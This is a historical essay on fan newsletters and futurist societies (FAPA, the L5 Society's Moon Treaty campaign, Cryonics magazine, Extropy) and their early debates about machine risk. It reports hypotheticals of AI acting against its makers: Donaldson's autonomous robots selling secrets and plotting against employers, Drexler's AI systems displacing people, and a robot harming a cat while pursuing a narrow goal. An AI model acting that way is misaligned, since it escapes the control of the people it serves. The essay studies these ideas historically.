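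FAPA still exists, though its waiting list had disappeared by the mid-1990s and it had only 13 members at the start of 2022. When a fan historian known as elf tried to join in 2021, she first had to find out whether it was still going.

### The future in the mailings

An apa devoted to futurism, libertarian politics or technology would have been a natural meeting place for future transhumanists, but there is no good evidence of one whose members later joined transhumanist circles. Fancyclopedia and Fanlore include none on these subjects among their examples, which cover films, comics, sex, *Star Trek* and the fantasy writer Robert E. Howard. There were hundreds of fan apas, many of them small, so one could easily have escaped notice. An apa's stated subject is also a poor guide to what its members discussed. One fan quoted on Fanlore ran the mailings of an apa about Marvel comics although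 she didn't read comics, having joined to keep in touch with friends.

FAPA members also discussed the real future. In the issue where he wrote about war, Stanley considered whether the world would run short of power once coal and oil were gone. He pointed out that wartime demand was draining known oilfields faster than companies were finding new ones, and reviewed possible replacements, including fuel made from coal or plants, the earth's internal heat and sunlight. He concluded that people held "too many aces" to lose. He also thought that people who set great social and economic forces in motion were afterwards "more or less at the mercy" of what they had created. He found this encouraging because he was thinking of forces that discourage war, though a pessimist could have used the same idea to warn about machines.

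Machines that could act for themselves also came up, usually in a line or two. In March 1943, while rating a year's worth of *Astounding*, Warner reviewed Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", in which a robot's built-in rules for obeying orders and protecting itself cancel out and leave it running in circles. He thought it had started a wave of stories in which a robot causes trouble because of a device its makers had installed without thinking. He found this "a welcome variant" on robots that were simply bad-tempered, and gave the story six out of ten. Warner had noticed an important difference, since a badly designed machine can do harm without any ill will, but he went straight on to the next item.

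Asimov's robots came up again in the May 1966 mailing, which included *The Next Seventy Thousand Years of Society* (Graehugel, 1966), a survey of Asimov's imagined future that began with his robot stories. Warner later remarked on a resemblance between the laws of robotics and the laws of slavery, though there is no evidence that the survey prompted him. Speer replied in November, asking whether Warner would "rather have it some other way" and whether they should campaign for equal rights for robots. He then moved on to the idea of a fandom without the written word.

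In his first question, Speer assumed that robots would obey such laws if people wrote them. I. J. Good had written only the year before that human safety depended on the machine being docile, and someone in FAPA could have asked how to make a robot obey. Warner may have answered in a later mailing, and FAPA's thousands of surviving pages may hold a fuller discussion. A year after the exchange, in the 121st mailing, Speer wrote in *Synapse* that he had read a little about a chess-playing computer and wanted to know more.

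## The L5 Society and its newsletter

Unlike FAPA's members, who wrote mainly for one another's enjoyment, the L5 Society had a practical goal. It wanted to get large numbers of people living in space, and it used its newsletter to find supporters and tell them what to do.

### Two address lists

Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, calculated in 1969 that people could already build rotating space habitats tens of miles in size. The spin would press residents against the inner surface much as gravity does. Most of the material would come from the Moon or asteroids, because launching it from Earth would cost too much, and the residents could support themselves by building satellites that beamed solar power to Earth. According to Brandt-Erichsen's *Brief History of the L5 Society* (1994), one possible site was L5, a point on the Moon's orbit equally far from the Earth and the Moon, around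 which an object can stay without using fuel. O'Neill presented the habitats in *Physics Today* in September 1974.

Keith Henson (1989) recalls in *Postmortem on L5* that a climbing partner brought him the article within hours of its reaching Tucson, Arizona, where he and his wife, Carolyn, ran a small electronics company. When a speaker dropped out of O'Neill's May 1975 conference, the Hensons filled the slot with a paper on growing food in space. Keith admits that he cribbed much of it from Robert Heinlein's science-fiction novel *Farmer in the Sky*.

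At the conference, an engineer named Gerald Driggers passed round a sign-up sheet for a newsletter. He never got it going, and the names eventually went to the Hensons. Carolyn also got O'Neill's address list. The couple incorporated the society in August 1975, and in September they mailed a four-page newsletter, *L5 News*, to everyone on both lists. Morris Udall, an Arizona congressman then running for president, had agreed to support O'Neill and wanted public recognition for it, so the first issue featured him. It also announced that the society's long-range goal was to disband at a mass meeting at L5.

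The Hensons thus began with the addresses of people who already cared about the subject, which a fanzine editor might have taken years to collect. But the society had only 126 members at the end of November, according to *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986), a history of American groups that campaigned for spaceflight. It gained many more in September 1976, when the novelist Jerry Pournelle persuaded Keith to address about 1,500 people at a science-fiction convention in Kansas City.

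The September masthead of L-5 News (1977) lists dues of $20 a year, or $10 for students, of which $3 paid for the monthly newsletter. The November issue of L-5 News (1977) reports an average print run of 2,000 copies over the past year. The September run was 2,200 copies, and 1,589 of them were mailed to subscribers. By December 1978 student dues had risen to $15, and the board of directors listed in L-5 News (1978) included Heinlein, Senator Barry Goldwater and Isaac Asimov, whose robot stories had come up in FAPA.

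The society had about 3,000 members in 1978 and 4,000 by early 1980, according to *Time*'s *Moon treaty stirs a storm*. Brandt-Erichsen, who helped run its telephone campaigns, remembers a membership database of close to 10,000 in 1980. That is hard to reconcile with *Time*'s figure and fits better with the 9,500 or so that Michaud gives for 1984. By then the society also had more than 70 local chapters and a budget of about a third of a million dollars, nearly all from dues. *L5 News* had become a more general space magazine, and some issues covered two months. The last issue appeared in April 1987, according to the National Space Society, which the L5 Society and the older National Space Institute formed by merging that year.

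### What the Moon Treaty said

In July 1979 a United Nations committee finished a treaty on the use of the Moon and other bodies in the solar system. Article 11 declared the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". No country, company or person could own any part of the Moon, or any resource still in the ground there. Countries that joined would have to set up an "international regime" to govern mining when mining was about to become feasible. This regime was to share the benefits fairly, giving special consideration to developing countries and those that had contributed to exploring the Moon.

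The treaty left the details of the regime to a later negotiation, so the dispute was about what the negotiators would produce. The society's case came from Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer who had been the chief American negotiator on deep seabed resources for four years. In *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*, Ratiner (1979) pointed out that the UN had already applied the phrase "common heritage" to the seabed in 1970. Since then, diplomats drafting a law of the sea treaty had turned the phrase into detailed rules. A new Seabed Authority would decide who could mine and limit how much they could sell, and its supreme body would be an assembly with one vote for each country. Four groups of mining companies had announced that they could not imagine continuing to invest on those terms. Ratiner expected the same rules for the Moon.

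The treaty's supporters had a good reply, which Multinational Monitor's *Corporations Battle Moon Treaty* (1980) reports. The text set no rules for mining, and it said that "common heritage" was expressed in the treaty's own provisions, so the seabed rules did not carry over. Nor did it forbid mining in the meantime. One annoyed official told *Time*, "You'll still be able to make a buck off the moon". Ratiner also quoted the clause about special consideration selectively in his argument. He kept the developing countries but left out the countries that had done the exploring, although he had quoted the whole clause earlier in his testimony.

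Members of the society also worried about their privacy, because they hoped to live in space themselves. Keith Henson warned that governments on Earth would be able to search their homes there without a warrant.

### The campaign

The society's leaders had known about the draft since the spring of 1978. Eric Drexler, a young engineer active in the society from its early days, was among the first to see that it might threaten their plans. But they had no lobbyist in Washington. Keith had read an article about Ratiner, who was then lobbying against parts of the law of the sea treaty, and Carolyn contacted him in August 1979. He told her that about $100,000 would defeat the Moon Treaty. Some of the board disagreed with the plan. Pournelle reportedly thought the cause was lost, and Edward Finch, an international lawyer, favoured the treaty, but the board voted to fight it.

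Ratiner testified to a House subcommittee on September 6 on behalf of what he described as some 3,500 private citizens. He trained Drexler, Christine Peterson and other members to brief congressional staff, and they went from office to office. He later told Michaud that the society made him more credible, because he could claim to represent people with a principle at stake instead of money. He also drafted a letter for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. On October 30 the committee's chairman, Frank Church, and its senior Republican, Jacob Javits, wrote to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to oppose the treaty.

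The newsletter kept members informed and asked them for help. The October 1979 issue had the treaty on its cover. In January Keith took out a paid advertisement in L5 News (1980) that listed what the lobbying had achieved so far. The lobbying had cost close to $50,000, and the society had raised about a third of that, in donations ranging from a high-school student's dollar to $600. He asked readers to write to President Carter and, if they could, to send a cheque. The libertarian magazine *Reason* also asked its readers to write to Carter, and its *Editor's Notes* quotes Carolyn's estimate that the treaty's opponents had a 90 per cent chance of winning.

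In March, Carolyn Henson's *Moon Treaty Update* (1980) named the senators who had doubts and told members that government agencies aimed to decide by May 30 whether to ask Carter to repudiate the treaty. It also summarised a January article in an aerospace magazine by the lawyer Delbert Smith, who answered the treaty's critics and proposed that the Senate approve it while stating its own interpretation of the disputed phrases. In reply, Carolyn cited an unnamed Senate staffer, who had warned that the international court at The Hague would ignore any such statement and look at how other agreements had used the words.

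The critics had made a claim, Smith had answered it, and Carolyn answered him about two months later in a different publication. Others joined in on both sides. People could therefore argue in print over several turns in a few months, at least when they all had the same document and knew a decision was coming. The society used the telephone for anything more urgent. It had already campaigned by phone in 1977 to save a probe to Jupiter, and afterwards ran a hotline with news of space politics as part of a service that cost about $500 a month.

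The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on December 5, 1979, but the State Department had put off signing it, and Carter ordered a review. At Senate hearings the following July, the State Department's legal adviser conceded that there was no chance the United States would sign before 1981. Ronald Reagan won the election that November, and L5 News' *UN Moon Treaty Falling to US Opposition Groups* (1982) quotes officials calling the treaty a "dead issue". The agencies never submitted the review Carter had ordered.

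### How much the society achieved

Ratiner's own office wrote the account of the July hearings in L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980), assuring members that anyone in Washington would give them "all the credit".

Michaud gives the L5 Society much less credit. He concludes that members of Congress opposed the treaty mainly to protect seabed mining, and that few of them cared about developing space. The treaty was also easy to defeat because it had little organised support outside a small group of international lawyers and some academics. Thomas Heppenheimer, an engineer and writer who had been active in the society, told him that "L-5 was the tail on a very large dog." Fukushima (2026) argues that the major space powers in general refused to ratify the treaty out of national interest, since some of its provisions did not fully suit them. The Soviet Union did not ratify it either, although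 the Tucson-based society did not lobby there.

Still, the American decision may have influenced the others. A UN official told *Multinational Monitor* in 1980 that the Soviet Union would sign as soon as the United States did, and that another 20 or 30 countries would follow. Carter's government had backed the treaty at the UN, and the society's best claim to credit is that without Ratiner and the members he trained, the government might have signed before anyone in the Senate paid attention. The mining companies had the influence to stop the treaty, but they were busy with the seabed, and the society hired their kind of lobbyist to work on the Moon treaty.

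The campaign suited a newsletter because it had a deadline for the government's decision, an official to persuade, and a request that a reader could carry out in ten minutes. Members could write to Carter without understanding the law of the sea. The society's next campaign had the same advantages but failed. In January 1980 Carter's budget left out $5.5 million for research on solar power satellites. Mark Hopkins, a board member, organised between 500 and 700 volunteers into a phone tree, in which each person called others on a list and asked them to do the same. One Senate staffer complained that his phone rang constantly for a week, and his senator changed sides, but a House subcommittee refused the money. This time the society needed Congress to spend money, which is harder than getting a government to put off signing a treaty, and it had no ally as strong as the mining industry.

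A newsletter about machine risk would have had nothing comparable to work with. Around 1980 no government was about to approve or forbid a machine that could reason for itself, so a worried reader had nobody to write to and no deadline. The association that I. J. Good proposed in 1970 would have had little to do at first except argue.

### Artificial intelligence in *L5 News*

Some of the society's members turned to machine risk, most notably Drexler. He was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he became O'Neill's first research assistant on space colonies. In 1984 he was associate editor of *L5 News* and a board member, and the November–December issue carried his article on how AI would change the prospects for settling space.

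Drexler (1984), in *Space and Advanced Technology*, begins with programs that already did some of the work of engineers and other experts. Some could design a chip from a description of what it should do. Others diagnosed blood infections using rules supplied by human experts. He was most impressed by EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford that used rules of thumb to make guesses and to judge and improve the rules themselves. Working with people, it had designed the winning fleet in two national war-game tournaments in a row.

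Drexler expected such programs to reach a turning point, after which they would speed up engineering many times over. They would then hasten the arrival of assemblers, which are machines small enough to build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He thought the whole change would probably take no longer than the five to ten years engineers usually needed to develop one generation of spacecraft. His reasoning resembles Good's, since in both cases machines take over design and progress accelerates. Drexler added that competition between countries and companies made the change almost inevitable, and that only a global disaster or dictatorship could stop it.

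He reported that space advocates commonly saw AI and robots as a threat, because machines might take the jobs that would otherwise bring people into space. He thought this fear was misplaced. With robots, each task would need fewer people, but many more tasks would become affordable. By the time machines could do all the work, they could also build cheap spacecraft and settlements, so people could live in space simply because they wanted to.

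This is a fairly convincing answer to the worry about jobs. But it assumes that people will still decide what the machines build, and a reader could have asked what would keep people in charge. Drexler warned that "without great care we may not survive the arrival of assembler technology", but he attributed the danger to assemblers and discussed AI mainly as something that would bring them sooner.

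There is no evidence that anyone replied in *L5 News*. The National Space Society's online index of articles from the 1980s lists no replies, but it covers only selected articles and leaves out most general space news, so a letter about AI could easily be missing. The newsletter did publish long discussions of things that did not exist yet, including a six-part series on property rights in space in 1983 and 1984 and a five-part series on statehood for space settlements in 1986. It also published Hans Moravec, who five years later argued for going ahead with intelligent machines, but the article he co-wrote for the March 1983 issue was about rockets and skyhooks, which lift cargo into orbit with a long cable.

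*L5 News* thus published at least one precise and disputable claim about AI, written by an editor who could have printed any replies. Drexler's quarrel in print with the cryonicist Thomas Donaldson appeared in *Cryonics* magazine instead.

### *Engines of Creation* and the Foresight Institute

In a chapter of his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* called "Engines of Destruction", Drexler treated AI as a danger in its own right. Assemblers that copied themselves without limit could crowd out living things even if they weren't intelligent, while AI systems working together could out-think whole societies. Depending on their nature and goals, he wrote, these systems might gather enough knowledge and power to displace people who had not prepared. He concluded that people would have to find ways to make thinking machines obey the law.

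He also feared what governments would do with the machines. Even a cruel state needs most of its people as workers. With assemblers and advanced AI, it could replace labourers, engineers and administrators, and would have no practical reason to keep the population alive. This second danger does not depend on the machines having goals of their own. It would remain even if they were docile, as Good had hoped, because they could obey the wrong people.

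The warning reached people who had never heard of the L5 Society. In October 1987, COMPUTE! (1987), a magazine for home computer owners, reported that Drexler spent the second half of his book on ways to contain nanotechnology, and that the first self-copying machines "could doom human muscle and mind to irrelevance". It found his case compelling. Readers could not reply in the book itself, so anyone who was not convinced needed a magazine or newsletter to respond in.

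Drexler and Peterson, who were then married, founded the Foresight Institute that same year. According to Reason's *The Conquest of the Future*, they set it up to promote ideas about nanotechnology and deliberately put it near Silicon Valley. Peterson edited its newsletter, *Foresight Update*, which was for much the same people as the L5 Society's. Foresight Institute's *Archival site for L5 Society newsletters, history, images* notes that many in its community had been active in the L5 Society. The institute let a group on Usenet, a computer network of public discussion groups, copy an early issue, which had a page of letters and promised an article on AI in the next issue.

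The institute's advisers included Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, and the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who had chaired the L5 Society's board. Kantrowitz wanted a "science court", in which experts on opposite sides of a technical dispute would question each other before neutral scientists. Drexler had interviewed him about it for L-5 News' *Space Settlement* (1977). In *Engines of Creation*, he gave a chapter to such hearings before discussing hypertext as another way to improve public argument. So Drexler had been thinking about how to settle technical disputes for almost ten years when he published his warning about AI.

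Members of the circle were also starting to avoid the delays of print. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No 10* (1990) is dated November 15, and its articles were on Usenet by December 7. Anyone in the discussion group could then reply to an article without waiting for the next printed issue.

### Henson's theory of how ideas spread

Keith Henson explained the society's rise using the idea of the "meme", a word the biologist Richard Dawkins had coined in 1976 for an idea or habit that spreads as people copy it from one another, much as genes spread through reproduction. Lifeboat Foundation's *H. Keith Henson* lists his 1985 *L5 News* essay on the subject as "Memes, L5 and the Religion of the Space Colonies". He returned to the subject in his 1989 postmortem, after the merger, to explain why the society had failed.

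Henson said he had been looking for an idea like O'Neill's to infect him. He thought the idea spread because it suited its time. The energy crisis made solar power from space attractive, and forecasts that the world was running out of resources made people eager for a brighter future. O'Neill's idea also offered believers a chance to go into space themselves. When Driggers became president of the society, he turned it towards supporting a government space station, an aim that more people liked but few would work hard for. That left the society competing with the National Space Institute for the same supporters, and Henson believed that the two organizations would then almost inevitably merge or one would close.

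Henson's account fits what happened, but he wrote it afterwards, and he admitted that nobody could predict when an idea would take off. Others had simpler explanations for the decline, such as the loss of funding for solar power satellites and the high cost of the space shuttle, both of which Henson also mentions. His point about personal reward is more useful. If people work hardest for an idea that promises them something, a warning about machines would recruit fewer volunteers than the promise of a place in a space colony.

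Henson also suggested that space advocates might first terrify the public with stories of 140-degree summers and 250-mile-an-hour hurricanes, and offer solar power satellites as the answer only once people were in a panic. An idea can spread very well this way without a sustained argument and without anyone checking whether it is true.

The merged society's magazine rejected the postmortem, Henson believed because it was "too spicy". He sent it instead to Henry Spencer, a regular in Usenet's space discussion group who had written there about the society's decline. Spencer posted it on April 21, 1989, typing errors included, and noted that he did not necessarily agree with all of it.

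## Cryonics magazine and a 1989 exchange about autonomous machines

In May 1989, a month after his postmortem on the L5 Society reached Usenet, Keith Henson was at a space development conference in Chicago, helping to recruit for the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a cryonics organization in Riverside, California, that kept its frozen members in liquid nitrogen. Brenda Peters, who organized the trip, thought most people who wanted to live in space would have to be frozen to survive until they could. In the June issue of Alcor's *Cryonics* (1989), she reported that her team had handed out thousands of leaflets and that talk in their hospitality suite on Sunday had lasted until sunrise.

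*Cryonics* was Alcor's monthly newsletter, edited by Mike Darwin and Hugh Hixon. It usually had about 50 pages and cost $20 a year in the United States, or $2 for a back issue. In June 1989 Alcor had 131 members signed up for freezing, 245 associate members and 12 people already frozen. The editors said they produced the magazine in their spare time, and they were starting to lose money on it, so in September they raised the price to $25 a year. Just over half of the men who answered a membership survey that year were libertarians, according to the December issue of *Cryonics* (1989). Reason's *Cold Comfort*, an outsider's account from 1991, lists nanotechnology and artificial intelligence among the subjects that cryonicists never tired of discussing.

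### Why the frozen needed machines

Cryonicists had a practical reason to think about future machines, because nobody knew how to revive a frozen person. Steven Harris, a physician who studied ageing, explained in *Will Cryonics Work?* (1989) that when blood or a protective fluid flows back into a brain that has gone without circulation, it tears the membranes of nerve cells. Freezing the brain without any fluid also does massive damage. Harris concluded that revival would need devices able to repair cells from the inside, which meant nanotechnology.

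In October 1989, Alcor's *Cryonics* published a 24-page paper by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, on how such repairs might work. Merkle thought repair devices might have to go through the damaged tissue molecule by molecule. Each device would be an assembler with its own computer and arms about 100 nanometres long, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair. No surgeon could direct work on that scale by hand, so the devices would have to make many decisions on their own.

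Alcor's contract committed it to reviving members as soon as the technology allowed. Until then, members could not flee a disaster or vote to prevent one, and the technology they were counting on to revive them might also destroy them in storage.

### The odds of surviving nanotechnology

Harris tried to quantify this danger in the May issue. He used an equation that Dale Warren, a chemical engineer and associate member, had modelled on a well-known formula for estimating the chance of detecting alien civilisations. Warren listed thirteen conditions for cryonics to work and multiplied their probabilities. For example, the brain's structure must store a person's identity, freezing must preserve enough of that structure, and Alcor must not collapse. Harris gave each condition an optimistic and a pessimistic probability.

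He was nearly sure that nanotechnology was possible (0.98 to 0.90) and that people would develop it if it was (0.99 to 0.95). But he put the chance that humanity and the frozen would survive it at only 0.50 to 0.20, and the 0.50 was the lowest of his optimistic figures. Overall, he gave cryonics a 15 per cent chance of working at best and 0.23 per cent at worst. If he had been certain that nanotechnology was safe, those figures would have been about 30 per cent and 1.1 per cent.

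Harris had two reasons for his gloom. Self-copying assemblers would make fearsome weapons, and he thought most of the precautions in Drexler's *Engines of Creation* guarded only against accidents. He also reasoned that an alien civilisation with assemblers could remake whole solar systems and would probably not waste so much starlight, yet astronomers saw no trace of one. He inferred that nanotechnology was either impossible or horribly dangerous. Some futurists had recently suggested that intelligent life had never arisen anywhere else, and he found it telling that they did so "with a peculiar fervor".

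Most of this falls outside machine risk. Harris feared what people would do with assemblers, and he feared unthinking assemblers that spread like a plague. But he had made a definite claim and explained his reasoning, and three people replied within three months.

The first reply came in the same issue. Mike Perry, a computer scientist who looked after Alcor's frozen patients, had seen Harris's article in draft, as the editors explained in Alcor's *Cryonics* (1989). He objected that multiplying the probabilities makes sense only if the conditions are independent. Two independent conditions that each have an even chance will both hold a quarter of the time, but if the same cause makes both succeed or fail, both will hold half the time. Perry thought that seven of the conditions shared a cause, the popularity of cryonics. A society full of people determined not to die would keep cryonics legal,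 pay for revivals and take more care with nanotechnology. He put the chance that all seven would hold at 39 to 86 per cent, compared with Harris's 0.8 to 18 per cent, and the chance of cryonics working at 13 to 77 per cent.

Perry was right about the arithmetic, but it cannot account for all of his optimism. Even when conditions are closely linked, the chance that all of them hold cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one. If the chance of surviving nanotechnology was at best 50 per cent, as Harris thought, Perry's 86 per cent was impossible. Perry must have thought nanotechnology was much safer than Harris did, and his only argument for this was that cryonicists would make it safer.

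In July Thomas Donaldson, who wrote the magazine's science updates, objected in Alcor's *Cryonics* (1989) to treating cryonicists' fate as a matter of odds. He imagined a gambling house in Reno whose owner takes bets on whether he will do his own laundry tomorrow. Nobody should accept such a bet, because the owner can decide the result. Donaldson thought that cryonicists likewise had some control over their fate, and that thinking in terms of odds would make them passive. He said they should choose well-run organizations, open offices off the Earth as soon as they could, and meet any hostile "nanotech beasties" with a nanotechnological immune system.

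The laundry example proves less than Donaldson wanted. Drivers have a lot of control over whether they crash, yet insurers still estimate the odds fairly well. Harris had also said in May that his figures depended partly on his own efforts. Donaldson's practical advice was better, but somebody would have to build the immune system before the attack, and he did not ask whether defence would be easier than attack.

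Garret Smyth of London responded to Harris's argument about the silent universe in a letter in August. He borrowed a joke from the physicist Richard Feynman, who had told an audience how amazing it was that, of all the cars in America, he had just seen the one with a particular number plate. Smyth argued that we know of only one planet with intelligent life and cannot work out from it how long civilisations last. The aliens might never have existed, might have destroyed themselves or might be hiding. He also suggested that advanced civilisations make new universes and move into them, and that ours might be "a child's ant farm". His first point weakens Harris's argument considerably, since the silence fits several explanations, but Smyth did not address the weapons.

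### Donaldson's robots

Donaldson had already raised a different worry in June, in his essay "The Apocalypse Has Been Called Off". He compared some of his fellow enthusiasts to Christians awaiting the end of the world. They had expected nuclear power to end all struggle, then automation, then computers and artificial intelligence, and now nanotechnology. He noticed that they always chose something nobody had built yet, because real technologies come with problems. In an afterword he matched God with nanotechnology, the Apocalypse with the singularity and Christ with Drexler, to whom he apologised.

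Donaldson objected to the belief that machines would solve human problems without people having to take part. He said he had nothing against nanotechnology itself, and he expected people to abolish ageing. But he argued that many human problems come from wanting things that conflict. He described a man too shy to speak to women who builds himself an ideal girl. She adores him and takes up any interest he suggests, and within months he is sick of her. The man had wanted someone independent of him to choose him, and nobody he designed could be independent of him.

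The argument about robots comes near the end, when Donaldson turns to plans for people to redesign their own bodies and minds. Enthusiasts proposed to let nanotechnological computers choose the changes. He thought this would fail however people built the computers.

If we give the robot instructions, they have to contain choices we haven't made yet, and unforeseen situations keep arising. To cover them all, the designers would have to understand "the universe and all its complexities", even for a robot that fetched a cup from the next room. Changing a person's brain would be much harder. Even altering one gene involves a choice, since most genes affect several traits for better and worse. People often learn whether they want a change only by seeing what happens to those who have made it.

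If the robots were instead fully autonomous, making all their own choices, Donaldson predicted that they would form unions, insist on their rights, sell secrets to our enemies, plot to take our jobs and lose all interest in transforming us. They would be employees, he wrote, and "An employee is not a tool." He was not sure what anyone would have gained.

### The replies in August

The first replies appeared two months later, going by the cover dates. The actual interval is harder to know because the editors admitted in the July issue that they were nearly two months behind schedule.

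Brett Bellmore of Michigan was the only one who discussed the robots. In a letter in the August 1989 issue of Alcor's *Cryonics*, he wrote that it was silly to think we must understand the whole universe to build a robot that can get a cup of coffee, and equally silly to expect a man in a lab coat to solve all our problems overnight. The rest of his letter was about redesigning people. Donaldson had argued that nobody knows enough about the brain to say that making people more intelligent is possible, and Bellmore replied that nobody knows enough to say it is difficult either. He wanted a body that could survive being run over by a truck, and suspected that Donaldson disliked radical improvement in general.

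Bellmore was right about the coffee, because a useful machine only needs to cope with the situations it is likely to meet and can stop when it meets something else. A robot that finds a cat asleep in front of the cupboard can wait for its owner. But the cup was Donaldson's easy case. He went on to ask what would happen when a robot altered a human being, where a mistake could change the person who would have to notice it. Bellmore did not answer that question, and he ignored the autonomous robots.

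The longest reply was a two-page article by Max O'Connor, who had co-founded *Extropy* the year before and later called himself Max More. He said he largely agreed with Donaldson, then spent about half the article disputing a passing remark that science ultimately stems from Christianity. He wrote that science had also developed among the Greeks and Egyptians, and that Christians had often obstructed it, for example by opposing pain relief in childbirth.

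O'Connor disagreed mainly about the future. He accepted that new technologies had always brought new problems, but he thought this was because people had become much more powerful without becoming much more intelligent, which would change. Once people could alter their own brains, he argued, they could reduce their tendencies to stupidity and violence, and would settle their conflicts peacefully. He acknowledged that the singularity might still not come, since people could also use the technology for primitive urges and destroy themselves. He ended by arguing that optimism was more likely than gloom to bring about a good result.

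O'Connor never mentioned robots, and his hopes depend on the answer to a question that Donaldson had already asked. If people are short-sighted and quick to anger, they will still be so when they choose what to change. An ambitious ruler might prefer soldiers who felt no fear to citizens who felt no envy. O'Connor could have answered that people would improve in small steps, with each step making them better at choosing the next, but he would then have needed to show that the first steps would go in the right direction. Like Harris, he saw the danger in what people would do with their machines.

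### How good was the dilemma?

Donaldson had identified a real difficulty that became central to later worries about machine risk. People care about far more than they can write down, so a machine that pursues an incomplete list of goals may do exactly what its makers asked and still do something they would hate. Donaldson's shy man gets an ideal girl who meets his specification perfectly and makes him miserable. The people in Williamson's "With Folded Hands" have the same problem with machines that keep them safe.

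But Donaldson drew a different conclusion from it. He thought that incomplete instructions would leave people with a useless robot, or one they could never finish designing. Later writers worried that the robot would work very well and carry on when its instructions ran out. For example, a robot that has learned only to deliver coffee quickly may step on the cat rather than stop in front of it.

His autonomous robots are even closer to machine risk, because they pursue their own ends and try to push people out of their jobs. He treated this as comedy, and comparing the robots to employees made the problem seem manageable. An employer can dismiss a disloyal employee or call the police, and the employee is about as clever as the employer and needs the wages. If the robots could out-think everybody in the company, the same misdeeds would be how people lost control. Good had imagined machines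 of that kind in 1965.

Donaldson left this out because, as he had said earlier in the essay, he saw no evidence that intelligence, as people commonly think of it, is a real trait. He thought that what we call intelligence is bound up with curiosity, persistence and values, so nobody could simply add more of it. If he was right, Good's ultraintelligent machine made little sense, and robots would be awkward colleagues at worst. This was his main disagreement with believers in a singularity, and a critic who wanted to turn his joke into a warning would have had to address it first. Even if he was right about intelligence, a robot might need to be better than people only at some things, such as design and persuasion, to be dangerous.

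The dilemma also leaves out a third possibility, a robot that follows instructions in familiar situations and asks somebody in unfamiliar ones. Donaldson nearly proposed this when he complained that grey goo, the name for assemblers that copy themselves without limit, "never consults us, when consultation is constantly needed". Such a robot would have to recognise when a situation was unfamiliar, which is hard, but much easier than foreseeing every situation.

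It would not have worked for cryonics, because nobody can consult a frozen patient until the repairs are done. Patients could leave instructions, and in October Saul Kent, a prominent member, urged people to record their wishes on videotape, a service Alcor offered at $35 per half hour. But that brings back the problem of making choices in advance. Restoring a brain to its earlier state would require fewer choices than improving it, and the instruction is easier to state, but the machine would still have gaps to fill. Harris was willing to count a revival as a success if the patient kept half of his or her memories, and somebody or something would have to decide what should replace the rest.

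Another member, Cath Woof, came close to the same problem in an October letter about two patients with brain tumours. Doctors treated one because his tumour had made him violent. The other's tumour had made him apathetic, so he refused an operation. Everyone respected his rights, and he died. Woof wanted protection from decisions she might make in such a state. Her letter shows that even a perfectly obedient machine would need a way to determine which of a person's wishes to obey, though neither she nor anyone else connected it with robots.

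### Why the argument stopped

Donaldson did not answer Bellmore or O'Connor about robots in the rest of 1989. Alcor's September and November issues had no letters column and no article by him, and the October letters included nothing from him. His precise claim about robots therefore drew only one published reply, a single sentence in a reader's letter. Harris did not reply to his critics either. He wrote for the magazine in June, August and September, but on other subjects, such as the legal definition of death and an experiment with ageing mice.

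Slow printing is a poor explanation, because Donaldson did answer a critic that year on another subject. In August he published an article on whether cryonics organizations should make a profit. Robert Krueger, a physicist turned businessman, sent in a long defence of the profit motive, and Donaldson's reply appeared directly below it in December. Donaldson objected that he had only been reporting an economist's views, but he also defended some of them.

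They appeared together because of a new policy. Until October, Alcor's staff had sometimes printed a rebuttal in the same issue as a contributor's article, and many readers thought it unfair that the staff got the last word. The editors now promised to show contributors any criticism and print their replies. They warned that this would take extra time, since they had to post copies back and forth. Even so, readers of the December issue got both pieces at once instead of waiting until at least January for the second. The editors could work even faster when a critic worked nearby, as Perry had shown in May.

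Debates in the magazine could also run for several rounds. The January 1991 issue of Alcor's *Cryonics* (1991) lists "Round Three" of a debate about the cost of cryonics. Its regular columnists by then included More, Harris, Perry, Merkle and Henson, and Donaldson contributed an article on memory. Nearly everyone from the 1989 exchanges was therefore still writing for the same few hundred people, and any of them could have returned to the subject of robots.

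Cryonicists had more pressing things to argue about. The local coroner had tried to remove a frozen patient, Dora Kent, for an autopsy, and the authorities had raided Alcor twice. A dispute over another patient's estate ended in June 1989 with Alcor agreeing to pay about $650,000 in legal bills. Cryonicists could do something about coroners and lawyers, and the cost of freezing affected every member. Disloyal robots were at least decades away, and the man who had raised the subject did not think they were dangerous.

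Donaldson kept writing about what machines would need to revive people. His contribution to the January 1990 issue of Alcor's *Cryonics* (1990), three months after Merkle's paper, was called "What Are The Real Computational Problems Of Cryonics?" In 1998 he still had a column and was still arguing with Drexler. In January of that year the editor, Brian Shock, wrote in *Cryonics* (1998) that the magazine rarely received correspondence and that he was not sure how many people still read it.

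## Extropy, the print journal of transhumanism

When Max O'Connor answered Thomas Donaldson in *Cryonics* in August 1989, he had been publishing his own magazine, *Extropy*, for about a year. O'Connor, an English philosophy student in Los Angeles, ran it with Tom Bell, who also wrote as T. O. Morrow. "Extropy" was their word for the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) dates the first issue to August or September 1988. O'Connor and Bell made 50 photocopies and gave them to anyone who would take one. By no. 6, in 1990, O'Connor was signing his articles as Max More.

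### From photocopies to bookshops

The magazine's early subtitle was "Vaccine for Future Shock", according to Deku-shrub's *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives* (2017). The subtitle later became "The Journal of Transhumanist Thought", and major bookstores sold the magazine in high-gloss print, according to Extropy Institute's *Support our future* (2014). No. 10, which an Italian magazine archive lists as Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993), had 47 pages. The seventeenth and last printed issue came out in 1996, after about eight years of publishing roughly one issue every six months.

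In 2001 Ben Goertzel asked on the Extropians mailing list why the technology magazine *Wired* had thrived and *Extropy* had not. Another subscriber suggested that *Extropy* had good content but was neither sexy nor very accessible. More (2001), in *Re-crafting the extropian image*, thought *Extropy* was no harder to read than *Scientific American*, and blamed a lack of money. *Wired* had advertised so heavily when it started that he saw its ads on the sides of buses in Los Angeles, while he had almost nothing to spend on marketing. He also thought the long gaps between issues held *Extropy* back, even after it began to look better.

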